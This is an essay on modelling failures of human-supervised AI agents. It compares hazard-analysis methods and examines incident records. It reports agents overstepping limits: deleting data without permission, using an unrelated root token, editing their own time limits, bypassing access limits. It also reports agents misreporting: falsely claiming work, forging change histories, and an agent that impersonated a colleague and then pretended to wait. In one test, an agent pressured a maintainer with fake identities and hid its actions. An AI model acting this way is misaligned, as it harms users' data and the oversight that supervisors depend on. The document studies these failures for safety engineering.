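# Modelling the failures of AI agents supervised by humans

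## Agents, supervisors and the terms of safety analysis

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan and carry out actions through tools. Organisations now use agents to change code, move data and run computer systems, and they usually assign a person, the supervisor, to approve, watch, correct or audit the work. Analysing the safety of such an arrangement means working out what harm it could do, how often the agent goes wrong, how often the supervisor misses the mistake, and what could still prevent the harm. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals, who have worked on similar questions for decades, but parts of it fit AI agents badly.

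### From a goal to an action

A user gives an agent a goal in ordinary language, such as finding out why invoices go out late and fixing the problem. The language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps. A second layer of software carries out the steps by running commands, opening files, querying databases and calling outside services. The results go back to the model, which may revise the plan before it picks the next step. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call this second layer the action layer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call it the harness, which also covers the code that schedules checks and assembles what the model reads at each step.

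When a user gives an agent a goal, the agent chooses how to pursue it. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, call the difference between what the user requests and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its testers had put a time limit on experiments. When an experiment overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have shortened the run.

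Wang and colleagues describe an odder case from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner on the company chat where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. It never copied the repository or changed the account's name back.

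### Ways of supervising

Before the agent starts, a supervisor can limit which directories it may open, which services it may call and how much it may spend, and can require it to get permission for certain actions. Passi and Singh call this steering, and they include reviewing the plan with the agent. Steering can prevent only the mistakes that somebody anticipated.

During the run, the supervisor can watch the agent's steps on a live display and stop the agent. The supervisor can also answer approval prompts, each of which lets them allow or refuse one action before the agent carries it out. Prompts give the supervisor a chance to prevent damage, but approving every action might take nearly as much work as doing the job alone. Some organisations therefore add a checker, an automated classifier that allows or blocks actions before they run, but the checker also makes mistakes.

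An auditor reads the output and the log afterwards and tries to reconstruct what happened, which can be slow even for trivial work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to name which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a full audit would have meant reading 7,230 words.

Most deployed systems rely on people in one of these ways. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention. According to Passi and Singh, supervisors can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the agent, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it. They found that builders tend to give supervisors ways to intervene but neglect what they need to know and see, partly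 because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a readable account of the agent's work.

### Failing without breaking

An agent fails probabilistically when, given the same request, it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. A language model writes its output piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from likely continuations, and a small early difference can lead to a different plan. The files and messages the model reads may also differ between attempts.

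Even retrying a request is less simple for an agent than for ordinary software. A conventional program resends an identical request, which the receiving system can recognise as a duplicate. An agent's model writes the request again, so the receiving system may treat the second version as new and make a payment twice. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark cited by Wang and colleagues, simply retrying after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials.

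Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a task needs N steps, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the chance that all are correct is p^N. With p at 0.99, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang and colleagues offer the formula only as a baseline, since agents sometimes recover from a mistake and sometimes make further mistakes because of it.

The mistakes can also look like good work. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked agents to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. One agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the true mean, so the answer fell within tolerance, and the team found the shortcut only by retracing the agent's steps. Agents often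 miss plausible errors themselves. Wang and colleagues report an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 59%.

No part has broken in any of this, which is awkward for methods that were developed for hardware such as valves and pumps. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software does not fail but does what its developers intended, in a situation where that is unsafe. AI agents fit this description only partly. Nothing in them wears out, but no developer intended the renamed account. Repeated trials of an agent also give a failure frequency, much as trials of a valve do, whereas a conventional program normally repeats its bug every time it gets the same input. However, the frequency applies only to the combination of task, wording, model version and tools that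 was tested, and may not hold if any of them changes.

### Fault, error, failure, hazard, loss, barrier

People use the words fault, error, failure, hazard and loss more or less interchangeably in everyday speech, but safety engineers keep them apart because each marks a different point at which someone can intervene. The definitions of fault, error and failure below follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, the standard reference in computing. The definitions of hazard and loss follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis. In the example, an office asks a coding agent to remove the test accounts from its customer database.

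| Term | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The judged or supposed cause of an error | The request does not define a test account. |
| Error | A wrong part of the system's state, which may lead to a failure | The agent's list of test accounts includes 400 paying customers who have not logged in since spring. |
| Failure | An event in which the service departs from correct service | The agent deletes the 400 customers. |
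| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions | The customer records exist in one place only, and the agent can delete them there. |
| Loss | An outcome that the organisation or others regard as unacceptable | The office cannot get the records back. |
| Barrier | Anything that stands between an error and a loss | An approval prompt shows the supervisor the list before the deletion runs. |

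The words "judged or supposed" matter because analysts can name different causes for the same failure. One will blame the vague request, another the agent's rule of thumb about logins, and a third the manager who let the agent delete records. The cause they name depends on where they stop searching and where they draw the boundary of the system. If the system is the whole office, for example, the agent's failure is itself a fault.

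Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures. A fault can also lie dormant. For example, the vague request does no harm in a month when every paying customer logs in. A failure also doesn't have to end in a loss. If a second copy of the database sits on a machine the agent cannot reach, recovering from the same deletion takes an afternoon's work.

Newcomers get the term "hazard" wrong most often, usually by listing causes such as a distracted operator. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone then dies may depend on the wind and the distance to the city, which the engineers cannot control, so they try to prevent the release. The office's hazard likewise exists even on days when the agent makes no mistakes.

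There is often time to act between a fault and the failure it causes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the typical fault occurred 18% of the way into the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough, because a language model annotated the records, with high confidence in only 38 of them. They do suggest that a barrier that checks the agent's own log could find evidence of errors before the failure.

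### Three families of method

Reliability analysis starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. These are usually drawn as a fault tree, in which an AND gate means that all the events below it must happen and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. NASA and aircraft makers had such tools by 1971, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a historian's account from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The method became famous through the NRC's own *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed with Saul Levine. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says Rasmussen's idea was to calculate the odds of innumerable chains of component failures and add them up into the risk of a major accident. An outside committee praised the method in the late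 1970s but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disowned the executive summary. The study had named small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Both played a part in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the approach came back into favour. Analysts who use it assume that they can list the ways of failing in advance and put a probability on each. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, think the approach would need a good deal of adaptation to suit language models, because such models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

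Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, roughly as reliability analysis does for parts. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, traces it to nuclear weapons assembly, although people associate it with nuclear control rooms. Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories collected data on human performance in weapons assembly in the 1960s. Swain presented his technique in 1962 and applied it to power plants in the 1975 study. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, expanded that work into a draft manual. The analyst divides a job into small tasks, looks for conditions that help or hinder the person (performance influencing factors, such as time pressure or a poor display), and arrives at a human error probability, the estimated chance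 of failing at the task. For skilled actions, Boring gives typical values between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The method assumes that a task has a baseline error rate, which circumstances shift predictably. It treats an error mainly as a product of the situation and puts little blame on the person.

Accident models are theories of how accidents come about. James Reason, a British psychologist, compared an organisation's barriers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open and close, and occasionally line up to let an accident through. He thought many of the holes came from management decisions taken long before. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer unrelated to the reactor study's director, described how pressure to save money and effort moves everyday work towards the limits of what is safe. Nancy Leveson of MIT treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident happens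 when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a component has failed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of rental cars that brought Washington state's ferries to a standstill one day. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, which worked as designed, and no one could drive the cars ashore. Leveson and Thomas regard Reason's model as another chain of failures. This seems a little unfair to Reason, whose point was largely about management. All three theorists assume that the causes of an accident lie in how the system is organised as much as in the actions of the last person involved.

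### Why the approver's day is part of the system

Engineers call a system socio-technical when its behaviour depends on people and rules as well as machines. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. When an engineer supervises an agent, the company decides how many approval prompts the engineer must answer, what other deadlines they have, and how it reacts when a refusal delays a release. By this rule, all of these decisions belong inside the boundary.

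Leveson's account of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands shows what an analyst misses by stopping at the operators' error. The protective devices worked as designed, and the operators turned up the heat when it was already too high. But nobody had trained them in starting up the plant, the automatic control system gave them almost no help during a start, and they had written their own work instructions without the experience to do so. Management seems to have relied on them to notice anything strange and stop the process.

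An engineer asked to keep "an eye" on a coding agent is in much the same position. Answering 200 approval prompts a day at half a minute each takes an hour and forty minutes, and half a minute is little time to check a list of 400 accounts. The choice of agent also affects the workload. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%, a difference that would not show up in an analysis of the models alone.

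## Setting the boundary, the losses and the method

Before looking for hazards, an analyst has to decide what belongs to the system, whose losses count, and what state the system must be in for those losses to happen. These decisions affect the choice of method, because some methods need a precisely defined loss and others do not.

### An invented company

The example is an invented company that keeps records for other businesses, such as the appointment books of medical clinics. An AI agent maintains its production systems, the live systems that customers use. All the figures are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

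The agent proposes 10,000 changes a year, or about 40 per working day. About 1 in 1,000 is destructive and unrequested, meaning it would delete or overwrite customer data that nobody asked the agent to touch, so the company can expect about ten a year. A checker screens every change and blocks some. The supervisor, an engineer with other work to do, receives an approval prompt for each change the checker allows. If the checker allows a destructive change and the supervisor approves it, the company can try to restore the data from a backup.

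The loss is customer data gone for good. If the clinics lose service for an afternoon while engineers restore the records, that doesn't count. The loss occurs only when two hazards coincide: a destructive change has removed the live data, and no usable copy exists. The checker and the supervisor guard against the first hazard, and the backup guards against the second.

The company doesn't yet know the miss probability of any of these barriers. It has to measure the supervisor's miss probability on changes that the checker has already allowed, because a change that the checker wrongly allows may look harmless to a person too. It has to measure the backup's on deletions that both the checker and the supervisor missed, because if nobody notices a deletion for months, the data may be missing from every backup.

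### Moving the boundary

If the analyst draws the boundary around the language model alone, the analysis can establish the figure of 1 in 1,000, and perhaps how it varies with the task, but not whether any clinic would lose its records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 types of failure in the interaction between an agent and its user. All 12 occurred at both autonomy levels compared. What users could know, see, stop and undo depended on how the model was deployed as well as on the model itself. On this evidence, giving the agent less freedom would not remove any of these types of failure, though it might limit the damage.

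A wider boundary includes the people and machines that check the agent's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety depends on how often a person and an AI system miss the same hazard, and that the accuracy of either one alone is a poor guide. In its example, a person who catches 80% of hazards works with an assistant that catches 70%, and together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). The multiplication is valid only if their mistakes are unrelated. If the assistant also misses every hazard the person misses, the pair misses 20%, no better than the person alone. An analyst who tests the person and the assistant separately can't tell how much their mistakes overlap.

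If agents delegate to other agents, the boundary has to include those agents too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) diagnoses failures of the network separately, at a level above the conduct of a single agent. It cites experiments in which agents in some centralised hierarchies overstepped their authority more often as tasks passed through more agents, even when they completed more of the work. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this increase.

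Once the boundary includes the whole company, the analyst can ask who wrote the checker's rules, whether managers reward engineers for approving changes quickly, and whether the password for the live database also opens the backup. A shared password could matter more than anything about the model. If an outside firm runs the backup and the analyst leaves that firm out, the analyst has to treat a failed restoration as bad luck and can only recommend ways to stop deletions.

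Extending the boundary to the customers would mean considering other facts, such as which clinics keep their own copies. The company has little control over that, so the boundary in this example includes the company and the backup but not the customers.

### Whose losses count

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, also put the boundary at the edge of the company. They analysed a generic AI developer whose own engineers use a coding agent. They list six losses, all to the developer: intellectual property, adherence to ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the code and infrastructure. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, and treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level. They argue that mixing the levels would make the analysis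 too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

That may be reasonable for a developer studying its own code, but it would serve the clinics badly. Their deleted appointments would appear on such a list only as damage to the company's reputation, revenue and legal standing. The company could then reduce its losses by buying insurance, without protecting any records. It can avoid this by choosing the losses separately from the boundary, which depends on what the company can control. A loss can fall on anybody, so the example names the loss of customers' data even though the customers are outside the system.

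### Six methods compared

A fault tree for the example would start from the lost data and work backwards. An event tree works forwards from a trigger through each barrier in turn. Here the trigger is a destructive proposal, and the tree has four endings: the checker blocks it, the supervisor refuses it, the company restores the data, or the data are permanently lost.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through the parts of a system one at a time and scores each way a part could fail for severity, likelihood and chance of detection. The analyst then combines the scores into a priority number. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team takes each step of a process and asks what would happen if it deviated from the design. For example, applying the guide word "more" to a deletion gives the deviation in which an agent deletes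 more records than the user requested.

Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for commands and approvals that would be unsafe in some circumstances. They use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to look for ordinary variations in daily work that could combine into an accident.

| Method | What it assumes | What it needs | What analysts tend to miss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
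| Fault tree | Combinations of yes-or-no events produce a definite loss. | A precise loss and a list of contributing events, with probabilities if the analyst wants a number | Causes that nobody listed, gradual change, feedback |
| Event tree | A clear trigger starts the accident, and barriers respond in a known order. | A trigger and a list of barriers | Harm that builds up without a trigger |
| FMEA | Analysts can judge each part separately. | A list of parts and the ways each can fail | Combinations of failures, and harm when every part works |
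| HAZOP | Each step has a clear intended behaviour. | A settled description of the process and people who know it | Steps that an agent makes up as it goes, deliberate evasion |
| STPA | Accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not a part fails. | A map of commands and feedback | How likely each scenario is |
| FRAM | People and machines do their best under imperfect conditions, and their work varies. | Observation of how people really work | How likely each outcome is, deliberate evasion |

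FMEA suits the example less well than its popularity suggests. "Checker allows a destructive change" and "supervisor approves a destructive change" would occupy separate lines, and both might get modest scores because neither alone loses any data. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, that combinations of several likely, nearly harmless events are often more dangerous than one rare disaster.

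Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can write down every sequence of actions in advance, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. An analyst can still draw a fault tree for the example, because the agent's countless possible routes to a destructive change all lead to the same three barriers, which the analyst can list.

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many that they missed, and it took less time and money. Leveson developed STPA, so the claim needs support from people with less at stake. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a study whose researchers thought both FMEA and STPA could help with AI in principle, but could not establish whether anyone was using them in practice. Carlucci and colleagues have since applied STPA and FRAM to a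 coding agent. They say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different map and found different hazards. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that a machine's work varies little, since an agent's work clearly varies a lot.

### The dispute over numbers

Engineers disagreed about whether to calculate failure probabilities long before there were AI agents. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, someone calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back early in the Apollo programme, and it was unacceptably low. The result discouraged NASA from further calculations of this kind, and the agency relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Leveson and Thomas, who oppose such calculations, describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10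 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Leveson and Thomas also object in principle. They think a failure must be statistically random to have a probability, and that neither software failures nor human errors are random in this sense. The objection is hard to sustain for AI agents, which fail probabilistically.

Carlucci and colleagues give more specific reasons. They set aside fault trees and event trees because both trace an accident to the failure of individual parts and assume an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They rejected numerical estimates because nobody has an established way to break loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. They also declined to rank their hazards, saying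 that a ranking from public documents would look better grounded than it was. They left the ranking to companies that have their own incident histories and review data, as the invented company does.

In choosing their methods, they cite *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques for companies that want to build AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett thought that fault and event trees alone were probably too simple for catastrophic risks, but that variations might be very useful. Koessler and Schuett also left out methods for making people reliable at routine tasks, because no routine task at these companies seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They advised reconsidering this if employees were ever asked to oversee a dangerous AI system. Answering 40 approval prompts a day is roughly that kind of routine task, although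 the stakes here are far smaller.

By contrast, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, keep both kinds of tree. They calculate risk as the frequency of a triggering event, times the probability that the whole sequence follows, times the harm. Where data are lacking, experts supply a range for each quantity, and a computer draws values from the ranges many times to show how widely the result could vary. Their best argument for using numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its builders know they have something to fix, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is much harder to refute. Numbers can also be used to set limits. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

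Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, share this view but warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. They looked at five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events deemed unacceptable. The invented company could do the same by forbidding the agent any access to the backup, whatever the estimated risk.

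Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and to write down the assumptions behind each choice. They use broad bands because a neural network has no parts like a power grid's generators and transformers, whose failure rates let an engineer work out the reliability of the whole grid. A network's behaviour can also change with each release, and it may fail in ways nobody foresaw.

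Jackson and colleagues report that a workshop of 22 experts reached no consensus on which kind of model suits which risk. Most current models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified, but modelling the connections quickly becomes laborious because 5 quantities make 10 pairs and 10 quantities make 45. Adding detail to poor data can also give a false sense of accuracy. The participants leaned towards building several models and comparing them. If the models give different estimates of a risk but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, a manager can still act on the result. The two camps are less separate than their papers suggest, since Sean Fillingham and Jakub Kryś co-wrote both this report and the paper by Carlucci and colleagues.

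### Testing both positions

In the invented company, the log records each destructive proposal and when it occurred. Each barrier either stops the proposal or doesn't, and one can count the customers whose data was never recovered. The objection about triggers therefore doesn't apply, and all three of Murray and colleagues' quantities have a clear meaning.

The objection about failed parts is stronger. Suppose the checker allows any command on an approved list, the supervisor follows the review policy, and the backup copies every change to the live database within seconds, including deletions. The records could then be lost even though every part worked as designed. A fault tree can include "the backup copies the deletion", but drawing the tree does little to help anyone think of it. STPA is better at revealing such possibilities, so it makes sense to use it first and add the results to the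 tree.

Bands can also give a usable answer here. Suppose the company knows only that each of the three barriers misses between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the destructive changes that reach it. With ten such changes a year, it would lose data between once a century and once in 100,000 years. That is precise enough for a company that can tolerate one loss in fifty years, but not for choosing between a better checker and a second backup. The band could also be wrong. If the supervisor approves everything the checker allows, and the other two barriers each miss 1 in 10, the company would lose data once a decade.

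Oversight can also be lost gradually. For example, over two years, the supervisor comes to trust the agent and spends ten seconds on a prompt that used to take a minute. Engineers add exceptions to the checker because it keeps blocking routine work. A new version of the model arrives, and nobody retests the checker. No data have gone missing and oversight did not end on a particular day, so an event tree has no trigger to start from, and a fault tree has no definite top event unless the analyst makes up a threshold.

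Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. They intend it for loss of control, but have mostly tested it on cyberattacks, and gradual loss of control seems closer to the labour market case. An assessor could follow Wisakanto and colleagues in assigning a band to "oversight fails within five years", but with nothing to count, the band would mostly reflect the assessor's opinion. Carlucci and colleagues can describe how a gradual decline in oversight might come about, but without operational data they couldn't confirm that it is happening anywhere, or how fast.

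The company can still count some things, such as the exceptions in the checker and the seconds spent on each prompt. These counts are useful because the slow decline changes the numbers in the fault tree. If the supervisor missed 1 destructive change in 20 in January and misses 1 in 5 by December, the expected rate of data loss has quadrupled, even if the agent, the checker and the backup have not changed.

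## Learning from incident records

Because companies seldom publish their logs, most of what outsiders know about accidents with AI agents comes from users' complaints, founders' posts and a few official reports. An analyst who reads these records before listing hazards will find some that they would not think of from a diagram of the system. The records are far less useful for estimating how often failures happen.

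### 547 failures in ordinary use

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for failures of coding agents in everyday work, where nobody was attacking the agent or asking it for anything malicious. They searched GitHub, a code-sharing website where users can file public complaints about a tool, called issues. They collected 16,586 issues from the pages of 13 AI coding tools and models, including Claude Code and Code Llama. Three language models voted on which issues described safety problems, which left 789. The lead author and two annotators read those by hand and discarded setup errors, feature requests and bugs without practical consequences, leaving 547 incidents.

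To label the incidents, the researchers started with failure types from 185 published papers and added new ones as they found them, ending with 33 types. The two annotators practised on 100 issues together, then labelled batches of 30 and 39 independently. Their agreement with the lead author was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The three people therefore applied the labels consistently, but people who train on the same list may also miss the same failures if the list omits them. One incident can carry several labels, so the percentages overlap.

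| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% | A developer told the agent to add code and change nothing else. It changed a configuration file, and the system would not start. |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code in one session and added 555 lines that did not work. |
| Bypassing access limits | 100 | 18.3% | An agent left the directory it was allowed to use and edited files in another project. |
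| Forgetting context | 89 | 16.3% | An agent relied on notes that were eight days out of date and proposed replacing a working login system. |
| Claiming work it had not done | 86 | 15.7% | An agent reported that it had reversed a change that was still there. |
| Forging evidence | 53 | 9.7% | An agent made up a history of code changes after causing a crash. |

Researchers had largely been studying problems other than those in the incident records. None of the 185 papers dealt with destructive operations, and ten dealt with copyright violation, which appeared in one incident.

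The false claims and forged evidence matter most to supervisors because they often have to rely on the agent's own summary of its work. Al Hasan and Biswas call the false claims "deception", by which they mean only that the agent had no evidence for what it wrote, whatever its intent. In another incident, a developer was building a filter against offensive usernames, and the agent mistook the list of banned words for offensive content. The developer answered "no" to the approval prompt for changing the file, but the agent deleted the code anyway.

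The researchers scored severity from 1 to 5. They rated 176 incidents as high, meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of work, and 150 as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm. Together these made up nearly 60% of the incidents. Systems slowed down, broke or crashed in 411 incidents, users lost data in 170, security breaches occurred in 101, and 48 cost money. In one, an agent set up an expensive database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400.

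Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65% of the incidents. Another 46 involve documentation and 18 involve optimisation. The most frequent contributing factor, in 244 incidents, was that the agent dropped a user's constraint while pursuing the main task. In 141, it handled passwords and other sensitive material like ordinary files. The researchers tried to separate the model's faults from those of the surrounding software in only 15 incidents, and attributed nine to the model and six to the software. Fifteen incidents are too few to tell which a developer should fix first.

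### What the counts leave out

Nobody knows how many times people used these tools without trouble, so the 547 incidents cannot give a failure rate (a later section covers failure rates per action). They can't show which tasks are riskiest either. Repair and setup jobs produced roughly eight times as many reports as documentation, but if developers give agents more than eight times as many of those jobs as documentation jobs, documentation has the higher failure rate. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this limitation, but elsewhere they write that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", which their data can't establish. Their comparison of severity is better supported. Among reported incidents, the damage was high or critical in 65% of those from bug-fixing jobs, against less than half for documentation and optimisation.

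Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The number of failure labels per month rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, then ranged between 99 and 182. The agents may have got worse, or more people may have started using them.

Reporting is voluntary, and people mostly report visible damage that has caused them some loss. Silent defects, the errors that no test or alarm reveals, rarely appear in the records. The oversized database would probably have gone unreported too if it had been free. Successful supervision is also rarely recorded, because a developer who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to file a complaint. An analyst who finds that supervisors failed to stop most recorded incidents therefore learns almost nothing about how often supervisors fail overall.

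The incidents also come from a narrow group of tools. Many involve Claude Code, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to its popularity and busy complaints page. Accidents that companies handle internally don't appear on GitHub. Users often omit their exact request and the model version, so the researchers could not compare versions. Newer models have since replaced those in use during the study.

### The PocketOS deletion

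A detailed account of one accident can show things that a count of accidents leaves out. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles, and it rented its infrastructure from another company, Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline of the company's worst 30 hours in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

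On the afternoon of 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system required. Without asking a person, it set out to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that one program uses as a password to another. The agent searched the code and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes it as a root token, the kind with the broadest permissions. A single command then deleted the production database and all the backups attached to the volume in about nine seconds.

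The data was recovered, although the original post naturally doesn't mention this. Both Crane and the infrastructure provider had said so by 30 April, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Either another copy existed or the deletion was not as final as it looked.

The invented company counts only permanent loss of data as a loss, so by its definition PocketOS had none. PocketOS's customers might disagree, since Crane writes that some of them cannot operate without the software. An analyst should record the case as a deletion that got past every barrier Crane was relying on, followed by a recovery that he evidently did not expect.

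Second-hand records also introduce small errors. The report in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. Crane posted his account that Saturday and wrote that the deletion had happened the day before.

At least one other company had lost a live database this way before PocketOS did. Al Hasan and Biswas mention a 2025 case in which an agent from the company Replit deleted one after running unauthorised commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code.

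### Three readings of one deletion

The simplest reading of the PocketOS accident is as a chain of events. The mismatch led to the plan to delete the volume, the plan to the search for a token, and the token to the command. Breaking any link would have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could instruct the agent to stop whenever it meets a credential error, and remove the token from that file. A developer could do both in an afternoon. The instruction is the weaker remedy, because breaking explicit instructions is the most frequent failure in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection. Neither remedy would help much if the next accident began with a full disk and a token in some other file. The accident would also trace back to a person instead of the agent if the chain started on the day somebody saved the token in the code.

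Reason's Swiss cheese model directs attention to what stood between the agent's mistake and the data. Reason distinguished active failures, the mistakes of people in direct contact with the system, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers and managers create and that may go unnoticed for years. Both kinds make holes, and PocketOS had at least four slices:

- The staging environment was separate from production, but the token gave access to both.
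- A token can have limited powers, but this one could delete a production volume.
- A hosting company can make customers confirm a deletion or wait for it, but here one command was enough.
- The company had backups, but those attached to the volume disappeared with it.

All four holes were there before the agent started work that afternoon. Narrowing each token's permissions, delaying the deletion of volumes, and keeping a backup under a separate account would limit the damage whatever led the agent to delete something, or if a tired developer did it. The picture of separate slices is a little misleading, though, because one token went through at least two of them. The fault tree will have to represent such shared credentials as a common cause of failure across several defences.

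Leveson's method for investigating accidents is CAST, short for causal analysis based on system theory. The investigator first identifies the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, then draws the control structure, a map of who commands whom and what information comes back. For each person, company and program on the map, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its action made sense in that situation. The investigator then looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as a duty that two companies each believed the other was performing.

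In the PocketOS case, the hazard was that one command could delete both the live data and the backups. The map would include the agent, the developer who assigned the job, Crane, Cursor and Railway. A CAST investigator would ask whether the person who saved the token knew what it could do, whether anyone kept a list of tokens, how clearly Railway told customers that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, and whether anyone would have been available to take the job back if the agent had returned it. Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's API and the AI industry's marketing, but he was one of the participants, so the investigator would also have to interview the others. CAST deliberately leaves aside the question of who should answer for the damage.

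On this reading, the remedies are changes to people's duties and the information they have. PocketOS could make one person responsible for keeping a list of what every token can do and checking it before an agent gets access to more code. Railway could show customers what a token can do when they create it. Cursor could pass credential errors to a person. These changes would also help prevent accidents that don't involve deletion, such as a leak of customers' payment details.

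A company in Crane's position should probably start with the separate backup, because it protects against causes that nobody has thought of. The CAST questions take longer to answer, but the answers may show why nobody had set up such a backup and what else the company has overlooked for the same reason.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an account of an incident in July 2026 that shows more of the conditions inside the organisation. AISI was measuring how well agents could solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's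 Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides what the project accepts. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

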